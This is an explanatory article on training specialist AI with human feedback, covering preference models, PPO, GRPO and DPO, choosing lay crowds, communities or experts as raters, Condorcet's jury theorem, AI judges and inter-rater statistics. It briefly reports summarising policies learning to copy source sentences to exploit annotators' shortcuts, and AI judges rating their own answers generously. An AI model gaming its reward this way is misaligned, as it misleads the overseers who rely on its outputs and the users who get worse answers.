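# Training specialist AI on feedback from crowds, communities and expert groups

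## How human feedback trains a model, and what a group can replace

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where good work is easier to recognise than to define. For example, nobody has a formula for a sound medical answer or a readable program, but a suitable person can pick the better of two attempts. The judgements usually come from hired annotators who each work alone. A second AI system, the preference model (also called a reward model), learns to predict the annotators' choices, and its predictions then replace their judgements during training. Developers can replace the individual annotators with a crowd, a professional community or a group of experts. They can also drop the preference model and train the system directly on people's judgements.

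The method was first used outside language, on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare clips of play or movement, each one or two seconds long. They trained a model to predict those choices and used it to train the players. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece. Most later work copies the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

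### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a medical AI assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A correctly tells him to avoid it because taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests paracetamol and talking to his pharmacist. Answer B is warmer and better written, but tells him that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm if he takes it with food.

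To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write good answers to prompts (the questions or instructions that a model receives), then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This starting model then produced several answers to each prompt in a further set, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking saves labour because putting nine answers in order yields 36 pairwise comparisons. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

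The preference model learns from those pairs. It is normally a language model too, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. What ties the number to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r(x,A)$ is the reward for answer A, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person picks A over B. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues compare these rewards to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

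Training adjusts the preference model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. If seven out of ten annotators pick answer A to the warfarin question, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

### Tuning the policy

In the last stage the starting model becomes the policy, the model under training. It answers fresh prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The policy $\pi$ should maximise

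$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $y$ is an answer that the policy writes to question $x$ and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting: if the policy has become 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the logarithm is 2 and that answer loses $2\beta$ of its reward. The developer sets $\beta$.

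The penalty matters because the preference model has learned from answers that resemble the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the style of a passage, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Three algorithms are common in work on human feedback. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, compares each answer's reward with the reward predicted by an additional network, the value model. PPO makes an answer more likely if it beats the prediction and less likely if it falls short, and it limits each update so that the policy doesn't change too much at once.

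Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value model, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Instead, the policy generates several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for all of them. This often takes far more answers per question than PPO does, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

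The "group" in GRPO is a batch of the model's own answers, not a group of people. GRPO drops the value model, but it still needs a reward, and a preference model is one common source.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate preference model nor reinforcement learning. For the policy that maximises the objective above, an answer's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. That term cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, so DPO can train directly on the human comparisons. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities.

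### What the preference model is for

A separate preference model scores new outputs immediately, generalises from few labels and smooths noise, though DPO shows that a developer can do without one.

Speed is the most obvious gain from a learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues had each policy write two million practice answers. At five seconds a judgement, one person would need almost 2,800 hours to rate them, and a doctor checking advice on drug interactions will want more than five seconds for each. Christiano and colleagues called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. With a learned reward, people had to judge less than 1% of what their system did. In *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods for text, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues likewise conclude that asking people about every output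 generally takes too much time and money to be feasible.

A preference model can only do this if its scores are accurate for answers that nobody has rated, and they often are. In Ouyang and colleagues' last stage, the policy practised on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 comparisons to teach a model a writing style. People then preferred its passages to the untuned model's 86% of the time, and using 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference. Summarising was harder, and the preference model had to keep learning from new labels as the policy changed. In 71% of comparisons on one of the two sets of texts, annotators preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained only on labels from the beginning.

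Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) measured the benefit in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen university students rated 800 machine translations from German to English on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Their translation system started at 27.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Training directly on the ratings raised the score to 27.5, while training with a reward model fitted to the same ratings raised it to 28.1.

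Direct training still stopped at 27.5 when computed scores, which contained no human inconsistency, replaced the students' ratings. The small number of rated translations therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the unreliability of the raters. The comparison slightly favors the reward model, which also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, and the two methods used different learning algorithms.

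These choices are still noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ziegler and his co-authors, choosing the best of four texts, agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Christiano and colleagues built into their formula an assumption that a person answers at random in one case out of ten. When a model is fitted to thousands of choices, one careless click on the warfarin question has little effect beside many sound judgements on similar questions. But this works only for errors that differ from person to person, because if most annotators make the same mistake, the preference model learns it.

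### Why a few annotators are a weak basis in specialist fields

In the example of the man with the sore knee, seven of ten lay annotators might choose answer B. They know that people take ibuprofen with food but not that it is dangerous with warfarin, and B reads better. The preference model would then give B the higher reward, by the same 0.85 as before, and training would push the policy towards advice that could put the patient in hospital. Hiring a hundred more annotators of the same kind would only make that wrong number more precise, because the Bradley–Terry formula estimates what share of raters will choose an answer, not whether the answer is true.

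Raters without specialist knowledge also leave gaps in the feedback, because they do not ask specialist questions. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between its replies, but few of their conversations were about code. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that they were not told to test the model's programming and probably had little skill at it themselves. Specialists and non-specialists can also judge the same work very differently. Fernandes and colleagues cite a machine translation comparison in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the competing systems in a completely different order.

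Annotators who lack knowledge or time use shortcuts to judge outputs, and the policy learns to produce what those shortcuts favour. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The annotators had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had not been told to penalise copying, and some apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

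Even two competent doctors may differ on how bluntly to warn the man, or how readily to send him to a clinic. Training fits the model to whatever the annotators favour on such points. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. To check whether the result pleased only those 40, they also used a separate set of annotators who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That is somewhat reassuring, but these annotators came from the same vendors, and nobody chose them for expertise in any field.

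### Two substitutions

A developer can respond to this in two separate ways, by changing who rates or by removing the preference model. People easily confuse the two because both go under names like "community feedback", but they address different problems. New raters can bring knowledge or a broader range of views, and the rest of the training may stay the same. Removing the preference model eliminates a source of error between the people and the policy, but the developer also loses the model's speed, generalisation and smoothing, and has to get them some other way or do without.

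In the standard procedure, even with forty contractors, each ranking enters the data as one person's choice, and no step combines several people's views of the same answer. Three kinds of group can supply pooled judgements instead.

A crowd is a group of many raters who are recruited for the task and judge independently. They need not know each other. For the warfarin question, the crowd might be two hundred paid volunteers from a research website, and the developer would combine their answers.

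A community is a group of people who already share a practice or a platform, and whose ordinary votes, ratings or citations serve as feedback. Doctors who vote on each other's replies in a professional forum are a community in this sense, even if none of them is thinking about AI training. So are users who rate Community Notes on the social network X and scientists who cite one another's papers.

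An expert group is a selected set of qualified practitioners, such as five pharmacists who specialise in blood thinners. Its members can judge the model's answers themselves or write the standards others use to judge them, for example in a rubric (a list of grading criteria).

Any of these can work with or without a preference model. Developers have trained preference models on the activity of Reddit and Stack Overflow users. According to Fernandes and colleagues, this yields far more data than hired annotators do, but the data is noisier. In *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, Wong and Tan (2025) instead calculate the reward directly from several annotators' marks on a program.

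| Who rates | With a preference model | Without a separate preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | InstructGPT: Ouyang and colleagues train a preference model on contractors' rankings | DPO: *Direct Preference Optimization* tunes the policy on human comparisons of dialogue replies and summaries |
| A group | Votes on Reddit or Stack Overflow train a preference model, a practice that Fernandes and colleagues describe | Wong and Tan combine several annotators' marks on code into the reward |

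Moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right changes the raters and also removes the preference model. If the resulting model is better, either change or both could be the cause, and only a comparison with one of the other two cells can separate their effects.

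## Who should give the feedback

A developer who wants to replace individual annotators can turn to five kinds of people. Lay crowds and experts are paid to rate outputs. Standing communities and ordinary users produce feedback as a by-product of what they already do. The people a system affects may never use it. For example, when a hospital's AI system drafts letters to patients, the doctors use the system, but the letters affect the patients.

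| Source | Can judge | Cannot see | Cost and speed | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid lay crowd | Clarity, tone, offensiveness, obvious mistakes | Errors that only training reveals | Cheap; results within days | People who don't do online piecework, and most specialists |
| Paid experts | Correctness, completeness, safety | How an answer reads to a layperson | Expensive and slow | Practitioners too busy for extra work |
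| Standing community | Questions its members meet in practice | What outsiders need | Nearly free, but not available on demand | Outsiders and members who rarely take part |
| Ordinary users | Whether an answer was usable and seemed to help | Harm that appears later or that they never trace to the answer | Free and immediate | People who avoid the system or never rate it |
| People affected | Which harms matter to them and which trade-offs they accept | Technical errors | Slow, because the developer has to find and recruit them | People too ill, too young or too hard to reach |

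Lay opinions are cheap to collect. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) gathered 115 people's judgments of 15 medical chatbot conversations in two days. Recruitment cost 1,500 Swiss francs, or less than one franc per judgment. Reactions from ordinary users cost even less, but a model trained on them can learn to please people instead of helping them.

The Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where physicians and medical students practise on teaching cases, shows what a community can supply. By the end of 2018 its 14,000 users had made more than 230,000 contributions, but these users were far from a cross-section of medicine. Of the 2,069 studied in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), 91% were in the United States and only 2.5% were surgeons. Twenty-two had each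 solved more than 100 of the cases in the sample, while 748 had solved just one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends experts for safety-critical evaluation, such as checking medical advice, and carefully supervised crowds for the large sets of comparisons that train a preference model. This is a sensible way to save money in general-purpose systems. But in a medical system, the training comparisons also affect whether the advice is safe, so the problems lay raters miss matter a great deal.

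### What lay readers can and cannot tell

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered online. Four physicians graded the AI answers and rated 44% as low-accuracy, meaning that most of their verdicts on the answer were "maybe" or "no". Ninety-six lay people each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers and 95% of the accurate AI answers.

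These readers may have been rewarding clarity. They rated the doctors' answers 3.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, and both kinds of AI answer about 4.5. GPT-3 is obsolete, but a similar pattern appears with later models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 questions from a Reddit medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences and put ChatGPT first for accuracy and completeness, while the lay raters scored all three about equally well. When physicians found a ChatGPT answer more accurate and complete, lay people tended to find it harder to understand. The groups were small, and some of the contrast may arise because the physicians rated accuracy while the lay people rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding.

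*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for legal advice. People in Britain saw 18 legal problems, each with advice from either ChatGPT or a lawyer. Fifty people who did not know the source rated their willingness to act on the advice at 7.23 out of 9 for ChatGPT and 6.74 for the lawyers. In a repeat with 78 new people, the ratings were 7.08 and 6.82. The gap disappeared when people knew the source.

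One problem concerned a father's ticket under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and explained the supposed offence. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and described a different offence. A lay reader is unlikely to notice ChatGPT's error. But the experiments measured willingness to act on the advice, and nobody graded all of it for soundness, so they can't show how often the more popular answer was worse.

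Denecke and Gabarron's survey is the best evidence on the other side. Five of its 15 conversations contained bad advice about common problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. Between 42% and 77% of participants disagreed that the bad advice was accurate, while 11% to 36% accepted it. A majority vote among those who took a side would have been right on all 15 conversations, although the vote on a headache with disturbed vision would have been close, at 48 to 41. No clinician helped the researchers decide which advice was accurate. Lay judgement may also be better on familiar complaints, where many people know the warning signs, than on something like a drug interaction.

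Expertise seems to matter more for finding errors than for choosing the better answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, but the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. A developer who collected only their preferences would miss these differences.

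Crowds do better when a task depends on ordinary understanding of language. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, recruited German speakers online and had an expert relabel 120 items. The expert's average agreement with individual crowd members was 0.65 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), higher than the 0.47 among the crowd members themselves. This suggests that crowd members' errors were largely individual and that a majority vote would remove many of them.

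In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), by contrast, the crowd agreed with experts less than chance would predict when rating the consistency of text summaries. The crowd's most common score was 4 for every quality it rated, while the experts' most common score varied from one quality to another.

### When a crowd beats its members

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose $n$ people, an odd number, choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each has a probability $p$ of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

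$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Condorcet's jury theorem states that if each person has a probability $p$ above one half of being right, and their errors are independent, then the probability $P_n$ that a majority of $n$ people is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. Independence requires that knowing one person got a question wrong does not make it more likely that the next person did.

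If three raters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such raters, it is right about 98% of the time.

If $p$ is below one half, the theorem implies that adding annotators makes the majority less likely to be right. In the warfarin example, each lay annotator had only a 30% chance of choosing the correct answer. A majority vote among nine such annotators is right 10% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is almost never right.

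Shared errors limit a crowd's accuracy even when the average rater is better than chance. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a common belief misleads them, such as the belief that food makes ibuprofen safe. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, since $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. But the majority of a large crowd will get the ordinary questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so the crowd's accuracy stops at 80%.

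| Number of raters | Independent errors, each right 60% | Shared misconception, each right 60% on average | Independent errors, each right 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 22% |
| 9 | 73% | 72% | 10% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | below 0.01% |

The shared misconception makes little difference with nine raters, but beyond that it cancels most of the benefit of hiring more people. The developer also can't find the misleading questions by looking for disagreement, because about 80% of the raters agree on the wrong answer to a misleading question, while only about 70% agree on the right answer to an ordinary one.

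Physicians on Human Dx came much closer to Condorcet's conditions. They worked on their cases separately, and Barnett and colleagues then combined their ranked lists of possible diagnoses, giving more weight to those near the top. A case counted as solved if the intended diagnosis was among the top three. Across 1,572 cases, individuals solved 62.5%, groups of two about 75% and groups of nine 85.6%. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, also found that pooling helped in simulated groups of general practitioners.

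If nine independent voters are each right 62.5% of the time, their majority vote between two answers would be right only 78% of the time. The physicians probably did better because wrong diagnoses are spread across many diseases, so the right one can lead the list without a majority. Having three places on the list also helped, but groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points when each physician and each group gave only one diagnosis.

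Groups even beat individual specialists in the specialists' own fields. Across 166 such cases, the specialists solved 66.3%, pairs of physicians from other fields 77.7%, and groups of nine 85.5%. A developer who can pay for several opinions may therefore do better with several competent generalists than with one specialist. However, these were teaching cases with known answers, and everyone in the groups had medical training. Even medical students, the weakest members, solved 55.8% of cases alone, so the study is no evidence that a crowd of lay people could do the same.

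### The market for professional raters

An industry now sells expert judgement to AI companies. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers, and puts the top rates at $150 an hour or more. Programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists do the work for clients such as OpenAI and Meta.

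One of Ziegler and colleagues' policies wrote two million practice answers. Paying experts $150 an hour to spend five minutes on each would cost $25 million. Pooling several experts' opinions on each answer multiplies that cost, although on Human Dx a second opinion alone brought more than half the gain that groups of nine did.

The market also affects who the experts are. Bianet describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in their spare time, and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work. Their position is precarious despite the high pay. Senior cardiologists with full clinics are probably rare among them, so a vendor's "medical experts" may be less experienced than the developer assumes. Some AI companies recruit clinicians themselves, as OpenAI did when it had physicians write the grading criteria for its HealthBench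 test.

### Whether AI can stand in for the experts

Developers could avoid much of this cost if an AI system could judge answers as well as a professional, but in August 2025 the prospects looked poor. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same guidelines that human experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. Four general-purpose models chose the experts' label for 64% to 69% of the texts on average, and asking them to reason step by step made the results slightly worse.

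More recent AI judges often agree with experts almost as closely as experts agree with each other. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine AI models mark answers to 3,800 German medical questions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 between individual physicians and the consensus of the others.

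AI judges differ more on harder tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested them on five kinds of clinical reasoning. The best commercial model for each task matched the level of agreement between physicians on three of the five, but no single model did so on all of them. On one set of difficult diagnostic cases, physicians gave the same score as each other 67% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their scores 68% of the time, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 30% and 28% of the time, so a developer who chose a judge by reputation could easily have chosen a poor one.

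Part of the shortfall reflects the experts' own disagreement. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that agreement between models and physicians ranges from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work such as extracting information from records. On diagnosis and safety it falls to between 0.47 and 0.71, but agreement among physicians on such questions is only 0.57 to 0.73. A separate review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found a median correlation of 0.69 between AI and expert scores across 13 studies, with the weakest correlation on open-ended counselling.

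AI judges also have faults that an average agreement figure can hide, and several of them matter especially in training:

- **AI-written answers.** In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace a human grader on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by AI. A policy in training produces only the second kind.
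- **Favouritism.** Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers more generously than unrelated models did. When AI models repeated specialists' comparisons of clinical tools for *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 favoured itself so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists'. Buckley and colleagues found no consistent favouritism in the three commercial models they tested, so this fault is not universal.
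- **Failure to abstain.** Philipp and colleagues' physicians declined to judge more often as questions became harder. Seven of the nine models declined in about half a percent of cases or fewer.
- **Language.** In *HealMed* (2026), a comparison of AI and expert scores for medical answers, the concordance coefficient was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and only 0.11 in Japanese, with 45 answers in each language.

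Many of these judges were small models or have since been superseded, so the newest ones may do better. But a stronger model may not share a particular panel's standards, and a little expert feedback can teach those standards to a weak model. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a small open model, on 93 scores that physicians had given to answers on just two of the difficult diagnostic cases. Its agreement with physicians on such cases rose from 46% to 61%. On three of the five tasks, the resulting judge, PrecepTron, agreed with physicians as well as they agreed with each other.

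PrecepTron is itself a preference model. It saves physicians' time but learns from their feedback, so it can pick up their leniency along with their knowledge. The developer still has to decide which physicians it should imitate. Buckley and colleagues suggest that researchers could replace generalists with specialists, or a national panel with local doctors, and see whether the conclusions change.

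### Competence and standing

So far the test of a rater has been whether they get the answer right, but some questions raise the issue of who is entitled to decide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play: extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, supplying evidence about something the designers don't know, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. Coyne puts InstructGPT in the first group, partly because Ouyang and colleagues preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

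The case for choosing raters by competence is strongest when a question has a right answer regardless of opinion, such as whether ibuprofen is dangerous for a patient on warfarin. The patient has more reason than anyone to want a pharmacist to make that judgement, since they will suffer if it is wrong. Coyne treats drug dosage as a matter of evidence, and so would choose raters for their knowledge of the field.

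One reply is that professionals don't know everything relevant. People who live with an illness can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, such as a treatment plan that nobody with a job could follow. This reply still requires competence, but it counts what patients know as part of it. A stronger objection is that a pharmacist can't work out from expertise in drugs how much risk someone else should accept in exchange for less pain. Psychiatrists and other qualified experts also disagree on questions like that.

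The case for choosing raters by standing applies when reasonable people disagree and no independent standard can settle the matter. Choosing raters for their knowledge then gives a small profession's values power over everyone else. Coyne thinks a random, representative group of the people affected can settle such questions fairly, as a kind of "mini-legislature". His main example is whether a model should take sides in a political controversy.

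Critics can object that such a group may have little real power, because the developer still writes the questions, chooses how to combine the votes and can ignore the result. Coyne warns that a company may claim public authority for decisions it still makes itself, and so appear to pass on responsibility for any harm. He answers that an organisation can bind itself, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. That works only if the company commits in advance to follow decisions it dislikes.

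The two cases conflict less once a developer splits the feedback into separate questions, as Coyne recommends. Pharmacists can judge whether the warfarin advice is correct, and patients can judge how blunt the warning should be. The choice of raters also affects how the developer should handle disagreement. Removing raters who disagree with the majority can make sense when the question has a correct answer, but in a representative group it excludes the minority the developer invited.

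Developers have begun to design methods that account for who has standing to give feedback. In jury learning, which Coyne cites as an example of the authority model, a developer decides which groups should determine a system's verdict and in what proportions. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group writes the principles, and designers may choose that group because it is representative. This leaves the choice of principles to people with a claim to make it. An AI system then applies the principles to individual answers, a task too large for people to do.

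## Measuring and improving consistency between raters

Well-chosen raters can still be inconsistent in three ways. Suppose some pharmacists score a medical AI assistant's answers from 1 to 5. One gives an answer about warfarin a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Thursday. Another ranks the answers in the same order as his colleagues but scores each one a point lower. Two others each score consistently and are equally strict, but they rank the answers differently because one cares most about completeness and the other about plain wording.

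Raters sometimes give the same answer different scores on different occasions, and averaging more scores for each answer removes much of this inconsistency. If a pharmacist consistently scores one point lower than the other raters, adding a point to the pharmacist's scores corrects the difference. Neither method helps when raters rank the answers differently. Clearer instructions or a discussion might help, unless the experts disagree on principle.

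### Agreement statistics

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. But two raters who call nearly everything safe will often agree even if they never read the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of each label at random. Suppose two pharmacists mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

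| | Pharmacist B: safe | Pharmacist B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pharmacist A: safe** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **Pharmacist A: unsafe** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers. By chance they would agree on about 88.7% of answers ($0.94 \times 0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.06$). Kappa is therefore $(0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887)$, which is only 0.29.

The low figure comes partly from the mix of answers. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which two rheumatologists look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. The example has two versions, and the rheumatologists agree on 38 pairs (83%) in both. Kappa is 0.63 when they see damage progressing in 37% of the pairs, but 0.45 when they see it in 80%, because the agreement expected by chance rises as one label becomes more common.

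De Vet and colleagues recommend asking how often one rater gives a label when the other has given it. For the two pharmacists, this is 96% for "safe" but only 33% for "unsafe". When one labels an answer unsafe, the other usually disagrees, and a developer of a medical system needs to know that. Gwet (2008) introduced an alternative statistic, AC1, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. AC1 is more stable when one label dominates, but it is 0.91 for the same table, so a developer who looked only at AC1 would miss this disagreement.

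A low kappa is easy to misread. For *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers checked 24 chatbot outputs for manipulative habits. Their kappa for sycophancy, which they saw often, was 0.11 (using a version of the statistic for more than two raters). They attributed this to disagreement about how much agreeableness is excessive. They may be right, but kappa also falls when a label is very common, and we can't tell from kappa alone which explanation is right.

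For numerical scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which in its basic form is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is how much the answers truly vary in quality and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is how much the scores of a single answer vary. If raters' errors have a standard deviation of half a point and the answers' quality has one of a full point, the ICC is $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. Now suppose that training removes the worst answers, so that quality varies by only half a point. The ICC falls to 0.5, although the raters are as careful as before. A developer who compares agreement before and after training should therefore have the raters score the same mixed set of answers both times.

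Two versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) help to identify why raters disagree. The "absolute agreement" version counts differences in strictness as error, while the "consistency" version ignores any constant difference between raters. If the consistency figure is much higher, some raters are stricter than others. If both figures are low, raters are scoring the same answer differently on different occasions or ranking the answers differently from one another, and only having them score the same items again will show which.

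Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for labels as well as scores, and when some ratings are missing, which is normal when a large crowd divides up the work. It is defined as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between ratings picked at random from the whole set. For scores, disagreement usually means the squared difference. Alpha also falls when the items are very similar, because $D_e$ shrinks. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

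Feedback for AI systems often falls well short of that, but developers can average several ratings. If one rating has a reliability of $r$, in the sense that the ICC measures, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. By this formula, averages would need about 25 ratings per photograph to reach 0.8. Low reliability also limits how good a preference model can appear, because the highest correlation it can be expected to reach with a set of scores is the square root of their reliability. That limit is 0.37 with one rating per photograph. It was 0.74 with the number of ratings the researchers had, so a model with a correlation of 0.6 may be better than it looks.

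None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right: lay annotators who all prefer the same dangerous answer agree perfectly.

### Ratings against pairwise choices

Many developers collect pairwise choices because they expect people to compare two outputs more consistently than they can score one. Comparisons also avoid differences in severity between raters, since a harsh rater marks down both outputs equally. In 2018 Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested whether comparisons are more consistent than scores for machine translation. An earlier attempt to train a translation system on 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop had given disappointing results, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

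Kreutzer and colleagues had sixteen students rate 800 translations one at a time. Fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, choosing the better one or neither. A quarter of the items appeared twice to measure how often people contradicted themselves. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure both this and agreement between raters.

| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
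|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own earlier judgement | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| The same, after dropping the least self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 remain) | 0.39 (5 of 14 remain) |
| The same, after dropping the most disputed items instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| BLEU after training with a preference model (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

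*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) cites the best-known figures, 0.51 and 0.39, as evidence that pairwise choices are not the more reliable format for translation. But the two formats were about equally consistent until the researchers removed half or more of the raters, and pairwise choices were slightly more consistent when they removed disputed items instead. People also contradicted themselves less in pairwise choices, though the samples were too small for this difference to be statistically significant. It is safest to conclude that neither format was clearly more consistent.

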